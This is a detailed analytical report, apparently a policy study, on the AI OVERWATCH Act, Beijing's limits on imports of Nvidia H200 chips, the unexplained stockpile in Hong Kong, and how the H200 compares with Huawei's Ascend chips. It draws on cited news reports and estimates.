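The AI OVERWATCH Act matters most for the H200. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025 so that Congress could oversee chip sales "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025). The committee passed it on 21 January. Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr voted against it, and fellow Republican Darrell Issa voted present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

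Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing H200 sales to China. Congress could then pass a joint resolution to block the licence. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has stopped a sale. The main effect would probably be to open each licence to public debate.

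That version would also have cancelled all existing licences for chips such as the H200, including those for any undelivered part of the nearly 880,000 AI chips that the Commerce Department had approved for China. It would have blocked new licences until the administration gave Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would have banned new chips at the H200's level, to stop Nvidia from designing another product for China just below the Blackwell limit.

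The ban on Blackwell shrank from at least two years in January to at least 18 months in December. Negotiators also added limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. If the negotiators kept the cancellation clause, the law would interrupt H200 sales even without banning the chip.

In July, lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The reports about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy then strengthened support for the measures. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the three bills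 to the package, Faisal reports. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill, and Trump had to sign it.

Gregory Meeks's bill comes closest to what McGuire wants. Roll Call (2026) reported that in January Meeks said he regretted that the AI OVERWATCH Act did not ban the H200, but praised its "robust guardrails". As the incoming chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he will be able to bring a ban to a committee vote in the next Congress.

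## Beijing's case for limiting imports of US chips

While Congress debated limits on H200 sales, the Chinese government was already keeping most of the chips out of the mainland. It gave its instructions largely in private. Officials offered no reasons for them, according to Reuters sources quoted in January 2026 in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The government's motives have to be inferred from a few public statements, people close to the policy and unnamed company sources. These suggest that it wants China's leading AI companies to have some Nvidia chips without coming to depend on them.

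Beijing can limit imports of US chips and still protest against US export controls. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). That is an objection to Washington deciding what China may buy, and it would apply even if China wanted no H200s. The controls also cover machines for making advanced chips, which a country trying to replace Nvidia probably needs more than Nvidia's older products.

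### Pressure against the H20

The Chinese government began by discouraging purchases of the H20. In July 2025, Washington said it would let Nvidia sell the chip again. That same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, which are hidden functions that let an outsider control a device or copy its data. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks.

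Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The statement also cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature", but it gave no evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

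Buyers had reason to take the summons seriously, although a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a security review of Micron, a US memory chipmaker, which failed it within two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

A later commentary, "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?", was less official than foreign media made it sound. Many outlets reported that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, had published it. China Media Project found that it never ran in the newspaper and that a young commentator had posted it on the paper's WeChat commentary account. The post was chatty and lacked the byline reserved for the leadership's agreed views. On 10 August an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that the H20 was not green,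 advanced or safe, and that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

The private instructions probably mattered more. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The government also required data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

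In September the internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits, and to cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The government was already discouraging purchases of the H20, which Washington also allowed China to buy.

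### From a customs block to case-by-case approval

After Trump approved H200 exports to China in December 2025, Chinese regulators considered capping each company's Nvidia purchases relative to its purchases of domestic chips. They also considered barring the H200 from sensitive industries such as finance and energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*. They planned to use "window guidance", informal instructions that officials can change without amending a published rule.

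Beijing's instructions changed several times in January. Early in the month, officials told companies to pause their H200 orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). The week Washington issued its licensing rule, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Officials also called in technology companies and told them to buy it only if necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now".

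Two weeks later Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, another Reuters report. US limits allowed those three companies only 300,000. But Beijing was still deciding what conditions to attach, and one source said the licences were so restrictive that customers were not yet placing orders.

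One condition may have been a quota for Chinese chips. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that buyers had to keep a fixed ratio between Nvidia and domestic products. If the ratio applied to the number of chips, a company would have to buy three Chinese chips for every seven H200s, so orders for 400,000 H200s would require buying about 171,000 Chinese chips. Reuters' sources said that same week that the conditions were unsettled, so it is unclear whether Beijing ever enforced the ratio.

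In March, Huang said Nvidia had received purchase orders and was restarting H200 production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). Two months later, Kress still did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Beijing loosened its position in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of US chips if they said how many they needed and why. They also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do (Feng, 2026, *Game-changer?*). The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* when the first chips arrived in August. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their US-approved allowance outside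 the mainland, and suggested Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

By early November Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The quantities under discussion had shrunk at almost every stage:

| Stage | Number of H200s |
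|---|---|
| Orders from Chinese companies, December 2025 | more than 2 million |
| Maximum under US approvals for ten companies | 1 million |
| Chinese approvals for three companies, January 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| Possible total of Chinese approvals, July 2026 | under 200,000 |
| Received on the mainland by early November 2026 | about 10,000 each for several large companies |

### Orders for Chinese chipmakers

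Sources most often say that Beijing limits imports to protect domestic chipmakers. Liu's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia* gives this as the reason Beijing withheld permission during the first half of 2026. A new chip needs customers to find its faults and write software for it, and customers who can buy Nvidia's products have little reason to do that work. In July 2025, Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, made this argument for using Chinese chips despite their weaknesses: "If you don't use them, the gap will always be there" (Lim, 2025, *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*). His company is on the US Entity List, so it had few legal alternatives.

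The H20 ban had already given Chinese chip designers an opening. While Nvidia could not ship the chip, they developed products for running AI models, some with more memory and others that used their memory more efficiently, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*. Beijing can preserve that opening by limiting imports after Washington relaxes its controls.

Import limits help Chinese chipmakers less if demand exceeds what they can make. Analysts quoted in Cao's *Why Nvidia’s H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China’s Huawei* thought the Chinese market had room for both American and domestic chips. Huawei could still lose sales later if buyers of imported H200s come to depend on Nvidia's software.

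### Fear of a cut-off and of back doors

Chinese buyers remembered Washington's reversals on the H20. According to Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026), Wei, the association's vice-chairman, said in January 2026 that such reversals made American intentions hard to judge. He also urged the industry to stick to domestic production. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026), called him highly influential with policymakers.

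Wei was open to some H200 imports. Tom's Hardware's *Top China silicon figure calls on country to stop using Nvidia GPUs* reported that in September 2025 he had urged Asian countries to stop using Nvidia's processors for AI. Four months later he told the Global Times that the "rational flow of high-end computing resources" helped the development of AI, according to Asia Times. The two statements are compatible if he saw imports as a temporary supplement to Chinese chips.

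Fear of a cut-off does not by itself justify limiting imports. A company that expects a cut-off has good reason to buy as many H200s as it can beforehand, since installed chips will keep working. Limits make more sense if Beijing is worried about long-term dependence on Nvidia's software, or if Washington could disable the chips remotely.

Beijing has not published proof that Washington can track the chips or shut them down remotely. Its suspicion about tracking could soon have a firmer basis if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, because Chinese regulators could then cite an American law, rather than a proposal, requiring chips to report their location. Location reporting would not necessarily let anyone shut a chip down.

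Security concerns explain Beijing's limits on who may use the chips better than its limits on how many may be imported. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly planned to allow commercial use while barring the military, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). This division makes sense if the government fears sabotage or spying. But the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, which hold data on hundreds of millions of people, and a back door would be as dangerous in their first 10,000 chips as in the next 90,000.

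### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing may also have held back approvals to gain an advantage in trade talks. Some US officials had presented the return of the H20 as a concession to China, Lim reported. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for it, according to Geopolitechs. By showing little interest in the chips, Beijing could avoid making concessions in exchange for them.

Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) read the January approvals as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned visit. Later events fit this explanation less well. No H200s had reached Chinese buyers when Trump visited Beijing in May, and neither government announced a deal on chips after he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. The July easing came between those meetings, and the sources behind it cited a shortage of computing power rather than a bargain with Washington.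 Beijing could still be saving large-scale approval for a wider agreement.

### What Chinese technology companies want

Reuters' sources said that by December 2025 Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. At that price, the orders were worth about $54 billion. True demand may have been lower, because buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need.

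The companies say little in public. Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent did not respond to Reuters in November. China's technology giants signal their needs cautiously because the subject is politically sensitive, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Alibaba's top AI scientist was unusually direct in naming computing power as the main obstacle to a Chinese lead in AI.

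Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Lim that these companies preferred Nvidia for its software, its networking and the speed of its memory. He added that Huawei competes with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, so the two companies do not want to rely on it for their most important equipment. Switching from Nvidia to Huawei therefore reduces China's dependence on a foreign supplier but makes Alibaba dependent on a competitor.

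Prices inside China also point to a shortage. One of Reuters' sources said that by the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over 750,000 yuan, or more than $100,000, per chip, including the rest of the server. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid less than 60% of that per chip for its two separate H200 cards that month. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) notes that the server price was a quote and does not prove that anyone paid it.

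The asking price for an H200 tripled over a year in which Washington lifted its ban on exporting the chip to China. Beijing's limits are a likely cause, but not the only one, since rental prices for Hopper chips also rose outside China.

The largest companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, have turned to a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export limits. They ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, Reuters reported in October. That is well above the estimated $20 billion maximum for H200s under the US approvals. The companies were still trying to buy from Nvidia a year after regulators told companies to cancel their RTX Pro 6000D orders.

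### How far Beijing trusts Chinese chips

Some Chinese commentary presents the import limits as a sign of strength. In March 2026 an analyst quoted by the Global Times said Nvidia's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. Companies probably did not consider the H200 optional, since they ordered two million of them and sellers were asking three times the previous year's price.

Beijing's decisions suggest that its confidence in Chinese chips depends on the task. By January 2026, Huawei and other Chinese companies had chips that rivalled the H20 but were far behind the H200, according to Reuters. The government had blocked almost all H20 imports but later allowed some H200s. It wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to favour Chinese chips for inference, where weaker chips are less of a handicap.

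Officials seem to accept that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough for training. Analysts told Feng that the July approvals were a "middle-ground solution" to ease a training bottleneck while domestic chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, told her that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap in computing power in the near term. Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, called the earlier approvals "a reality check" for China's AI chip ambitions.

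Beijing is probably accepting slower AI progress now in return for a stronger chip industry later. It admitted some H200s, which it would not have needed if it fully trusted domestic chips, but far fewer than it would have if it cared only about the next generation of AI models. The slowdown may be smaller than one would expect from the unfilled orders, because Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

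## Why the shipments stopped

Nvidia has given no reason for the halt, so every explanation rests on circumstantial evidence. Beijing's import limits may have left the company with almost no customers it could deliver to. Political pressure in Washington may have made the sales too risky, or Nvidia's new leaders may have chosen to withdraw after the scandal over Huang. All three could be true. The evidence is strongest for the import limits, because far more H200s reportedly reached Hong Kong than Beijing let into the mainland.

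The size of that stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's 2026 revenue from China is equivalent to sales of at most 165,000 H200s, but Reuters' sources counted about 600,000 in Hong Kong alone.

### What the US government approved

The figure of nearly 880,000 licensed chips comes from records that Brian Mast published on 19 November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists more than 879,000 licensed chips, out of 3.4 million companies had asked to sell. US law normally keeps such information confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allowed Mast to release it.

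The total covers AMD as well as Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists these approvals:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
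| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Total | 272,000 | 300,000 |

The listed approvals add up to 572,000 chips, which leaves about 307,000 for other buyers. Even if all 307,000 were Nvidia's, the company had licences for no more than about 579,000 chips. Earlier reports said ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 100,000 H200s, or one million in total. Seven of the nine entries are for 75,000 chips and none is for more, so 75,000 may have been the actual limit for each buyer and supplier.

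In tables dated 11 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) marked the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped". Testimony to Congress supports that label. A Commerce Department official said in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In mid-July Kessler still described the shipments as "trivial", according to the news site ChinaTechNews.com.

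The tables therefore show what the US government had allowed by early May, not what Nvidia delivered later. They also leave out the licences approved since then, which by July covered purchases by three more Chinese companies, including a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, according to The Standard.

### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the October quarter but did not report how many chips it sold. Reuters' sources put the price of Chinese orders at about $27,000 a chip in December 2025, while KeyBanc's analyst assumed about $20,000. The table shows how many chips each price implies, and includes a much lower price derived from a news headline.

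| Price per chip | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 (Reuters' sources) | 89,000 | $16.2 billion |
| $20,000 (KeyBanc) | 120,000 | $12.0 billion |
| $9,000 (implied by a headline) | 267,000 | $5.4 billion |

The $9,000 price is almost certainly a mistake. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) uses a price of $27,000 and Chinese demand of two million chips, which multiply to $54 billion, not $5.4 billion. The headline gives $5.4 billion as the value of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

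H200 sales in earlier quarters added less than $890 million, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. At that price, Nvidia sold at most about 122,000 chips in the first nine months of its fiscal year. At $20,000 each, the maximum would be about 165,000.

Reuters' sources described deliveries of about 10,000 chips to each of several large companies, which roughly matches these totals. Some buyers may also have paid for chips that were still in Hong Kong.

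Three people told Reuters that small quantities of the chips had travelled through middlemen and indirect routes, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia may have recorded some of those chips as sales to a company outside China, or may not have known where they ended up, which makes the count slightly less certain. But the quantities are too small to explain a gap of hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The unexplained stockpile in Hong Kong

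At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth almost five times as much as all of Nvidia's H200 sales to China in those nine months. If the chips came under US licences, nearly all of them must have arrived between mid-July and early November, because Kessler's July testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

Even without counting deliveries to the mainland, the stockpile is also slightly larger than the 579,000 chips Nvidia could have had licences for in May. Later licences could cover the difference, but Nvidia would still have had to send almost its entire licensed volume to a city where most of the chips sat unused.

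The simplest explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally records revenue when a customer takes control of the goods, so moving its own stock to a warehouse in Hong Kong would not count as a sale. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December 2025, enough to supply the whole stockpile, though it may since have sold many of them elsewhere. Chinese companies might also have paid deposits, which Nvidia would not record as revenue until it delivered the chips.

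Alternatively, server makers or distributors may have bought the chips, and Nvidia may have recorded the revenue under the countries where those companies are based. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says Nvidia asked in licence requests to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help sell chips to Chinese companies. This accusation suggests that Nvidia planned to sell through intermediaries, but it does not show that BIS approved the requests or that any such company holds chips in Hong Kong.

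But Nvidia's results are hard to reconcile with hidden sales on this scale. Its August forecast of $108.0 billion assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, and actual revenue was $115.8 billion. If that included $2.4 billion from China and another $16.2 billion from the chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia's other sales would have been only $97.2 billion, about $10.8 billion below the forecast. At $20,000 a chip, the shortfall would still be $6.6 billion. A shortfall of either size is unlikely in a quarter when the new Rubin chips sold so well, unless the forecast had already counted the Hong Kong chips under another country.

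The figure of 600,000 could also be too high. It comes from two unnamed people, and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' questions about it. Customs records could help settle the matter, because chips sold under the 25% arrangement have to pass through the United States. The duty on 600,000 chips would be $3 billion to $4 billion at the two reported prices, or less if the declared value were lower, compared with about $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales.

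### Who owns the chips and where they could go

Reuters did not identify the owner of the stockpile, and the evidence is mixed. Nvidia's low revenue from China suggests that it had not yet sold most of the chips. But it would be strange for Nvidia to leave $12 billion to $16 billion of its own products in storage while customers elsewhere were waiting. When Nvidia published its August forecast, Huang said that growth without constraints "would be a lot higher".

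Nvidia did not take a large loss on the chips in the October quarter. Its adjusted gross margin was 74.9%, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter. A charge as large as the $4.5 billion it took on the H20 would have cut the margin by almost four percentage points. If Nvidia owned the stockpile, it apparently still expected to sell the chips at a good price.

Nvidia could probably find other buyers, because it sells the H200 around the world. The main cost of redirecting the chips would be the US duty, which the owner cannot reclaim and which comes to $5,000 on a $20,000 chip or $6,750 on a $27,000 one. Shipments from Hong Kong to some countries would also need a US licence. An owner who expected Beijing to open the border within a few months might prefer to wait.

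Chinese owners would have fewer options. US licences name the buyer, so Alibaba could not simply pass its chips to another company. It also could not easily move them to its own data centres in Southeast Asia, because BIS still, by default, refuses to license exports to Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

James reported that Chinese regulators wanted most of each company's US-approved allowance to stay outside the mainland, but Tom's Hardware wrote that Hong Kong could not power the chips. An H200 can draw up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them could need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers.

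### Beijing's import limits

Before Kress spoke, chips were piling up outside the mainland while buyers inside it paid high prices, as would be expected if Beijing's limits caused the halt. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking about three times the previous year's price for an H200 server, so Nvidia still had interested customers, but they lacked permission to import.

The stockpile would also give Nvidia good reason to stop shipments from the United States for a while, even if it had no objection to selling more chips. At the October quarter's rate of 89,000 to 120,000 chips, 600,000 would supply the mainland for five to seven quarters.

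A used-up quota could explain why licensed sales stopped completely instead of continuing slowly. In July, Chinese officials were reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Nvidia had sold up to 165,000 by late October, so it may have reached the limit if the quota was well below 200,000. But nobody has reported the exact quota, and part of it may still have been unused.

Beijing had been letting some chips in, which is a problem for this explanation. Reuters reported that Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, not that it had cancelled the smaller permits. If those permits had continued, the owners of the chips in Hong Kong could have kept supplying the mainland, and Nvidia could have kept earning revenue from any it still owned.

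Kress's silence is also a little odd if Beijing caused the halt. In May she said openly that Nvidia did not know whether China would allow imports. She may have been more careful in November because Beijing had protested US export controls that same day and Trump was about to meet Xi.

The import limits may last. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, told Prior that Beijing's reluctance suggested it was confident it could replace American chips in the medium term. If he is right, a shortage of computing power alone may not persuade Beijing to release the stockpile.

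### Political pressure in Washington

The US government had not forbidden the sales. Deccan Chronicle reported that Nvidia halted them despite American approval, and the 16 November rule mainly concerned Chinese companies' computing power abroad. The January rule's volume cap was probably not the obstacle. Together, 600,000 chips in Hong Kong and 165,000 sold to the mainland would total 765,000, below Khawam's figure of nearly 900,000 for the cap.

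Washington could still have made the business less attractive. In the week before the earnings call, senior Democrats opened an investigation into Nvidia's dealings with the administration, and the House speaker said support for new chip limits was growing. One version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have cancelled existing H200 licences.

The threat of cancellation could have led Nvidia either to speed up shipments or to halt them. A company that expects to lose its licences normally has reason to ship faster, especially after the sudden H20 ban of April 2025. But H200s sent to Hong Kong could get stuck there if their owner lost permission to deliver them after paying the duty. Political pressure is therefore a more convincing cause when combined with Beijing's limits than by itself.

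Nvidia also risked embarrassment over its customers. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies in the licensing records, all of them on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Mast released the records two days after Kress announced the halt, so their publication cannot have caused it. But Nvidia knew what its applications contained and may have expected them to become public.

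On 19 November EconoTimes reported that California was investigating Nvidia too. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed the company, and his office was examining whether advanced Nvidia chips had reached China and whether the company had misled investors. Nvidia's shares had fallen 22% in nine trading days. The licensed H200 sales were 2.1% of quarterly revenue, a small business to defend under that scrutiny.

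If this pressure was the main reason, Nvidia should become more willing to ship once Congress settles the defence bill, provided the final law leaves H200 licences in place. Trump said he would not mind if no chips went to China, which gave the company little reason to hurry.

### Nvidia's new leadership

The case for a deliberate withdrawal rests mostly on timing. Huang left five days before Kress announced the halt, and Technopolis News linked the two events. Nvidia created its board committee on national security on the day of the announcement, and Harvey Jones spoke about how national security was changing Nvidia's market. The board was dealing with allegations about its chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy, so it had an obvious reason to avoid further controversy over China.

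Kress mentioned the end of the shipments while explaining what Nvidia's forecast left out, and she did not present it as a change of direction. She told investors "Our ambition will not change" and described the past month as "business as usual", according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. If the new leaders had given up the sales to reassure Washington, they would have had good reason to say so and take the credit.

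The stockpile is stronger evidence against this explanation. Reuters reported it about a week before Huang resigned, so imports were already blocked on a large scale while he was in charge. New leaders could have ended the remaining trade, but they did not create the main obstacle to it.

The date of the last shipment would help explain why Nvidia stopped. If shipments ended in October, Huang's departure cannot have been the cause. If they continued until 12 November and then ended abruptly, a decision by the board or Kress would be much more likely. The October results cannot settle this, because the quarter ended before Huang left.

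Huang's return on 23 November offers another, imperfect way to judge why the sales stopped. If the interim leadership stopped them against his wishes, he could try to restart them, subject to the board and its new committee. A quick restart without new permission from Beijing would suggest that Nvidia had made the decision itself. If the halt continues under Huang while US licences remain valid, Beijing's limits become a more likely cause.

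### What happened to AMD's chips

AMD sells under the same US rules as Nvidia but did not lose its chief executive in November, so its deliveries to China can help explain Nvidia's halt. If they also stopped, Nvidia's change of leadership is a less convincing explanation. If AMD kept shipping similar chips in large numbers, the cause was probably something within Nvidia or Beijing's attitude to Nvidia in particular.

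AMD had also made little progress shipping its licensed chips by the summer. BIS marked them "Approved, not shipped" in May, as it did Nvidia's. In July, Kessler said there had been very few shipments of "H200s and equivalents", a phrase that probably includes AMD's MI325X. Chinese officials reportedly offered that month to allow limited purchases of H200s, but it is unclear whether AMD's customers could get similar permission.

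Neither the May tables nor Kessler's testimony shows whether AMD delivered more chips after July. Reuters described the stockpile in Hong Kong as H200s, so it doesn't include AMD's chips. AMD may never have shipped them, or it may have delivered some without attracting much attention. A large delivery should be visible in AMD's accounts, because the 300,000 chips on EconoTimes' list would bring in $3 billion at $10,000 each, half of KeyBanc's price for an H200.

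## What the chips would change in China

How much the halt hurts China depends on what its companies can use instead. The H200 is faster than any chip Huawei sells. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong together have roughly half as much computing power as all the AI chips China is likely to make in 2026, though estimates of that output differ widely. It is harder to tell whether Chinese chipmakers grow faster without Nvidia's chips, because Beijing has steered buyers towards domestic products even when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

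### The H200 and Huawei's chips

Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Huawei followed it in 2026 with two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR is designed for processing a user's request, which needs fast arithmetic. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is designed for generating the model's answer, which needs fast memory.

The table combines figures from the Reuters explainer *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

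| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 800 GB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about 2,000 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about 2,000 GB/s |

The H200 has 32% more total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. It also costs more, so its advantage per dollar is smaller. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) puts that advantage at about 16% for processing and 32% for bandwidth. If the 25% tariff raised the H200's price by a quarter, the chip would offer about 7% less processing and only 6% more bandwidth per dollar than the 910C.

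Those comparisons use the manufacturers' ratings, which probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers concluded the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The ratings alone would put it at 76%.

The Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the chip's two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller ones to get more working chips from SMIC's less mature process.

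Epoch puts the 950 at about half an H100, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. The difference may arise because the 950PR performs about as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as an H100 does on 8-bit ones. Tom's Hardware also gives the 950PR 2.8 times the performance of the H20. By TPP, that would be only 42% of an H200, which is closer to Epoch's estimate.

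The 950DT comes close to the H200 at generating answers, with 83% of its memory bandwidth. For training, the H200 is still well ahead because it has about twice the arithmetic speed. Huang's claim that China can manage with its own chips is therefore stronger for running models than for training them.

### Large clusters

Huawei makes up for slower chips partly by connecting more of them. The H200's fastest links join only eight chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed. The system's rated arithmetic speed equals that of about 290 H200s. But it uses nearly four times as much electricity as comparable Nvidia systems built with Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

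Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the last quarter of 2026. It connects 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack, 16 racks in each pod and eight pods in total. Data traveling between distant chips shares links with other traffic, so a training run can slow down unless the software keeps most exchanges between nearby chips. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

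Huawei will also struggle to build many of these systems. Even assuming high chip production, McGuire expected it to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

Huawei already runs a large data centre on its own chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips have the combined rated speed of 81,000 H100s. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, but the measure does not account for the H200's better memory.

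Horinger's computing equipment uses about 170 megawatts. Nvidia's H200s would need about 103 megawatts to reach the same rated speed, not counting the network between servers, based on the Institute for Progress's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight of the chips. A country with plenty of electricity can accept that difference. Horinger's size is a bigger weakness, since it has just 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

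### How much computing power China makes

The highest of the main estimates of Huawei's 2026 output is nine times the lowest. The table converts them into H100-equivalents, using the rated speeds above for McGuire's chips. The estimate that Feith cited to the Senate, from the Institute for Progress, is in B300s. The table converts it using the B300's speed on 8-bit numbers for the lower bound and TPP for the upper bound.

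| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100-equivalents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | – | about 140,000 to 550,000 | 1–2% of US output |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | about 630,000 | under 3% of Nvidia's output |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | about 1.27 million | about 4% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 880,000 | under 4% of Nvidia's output |

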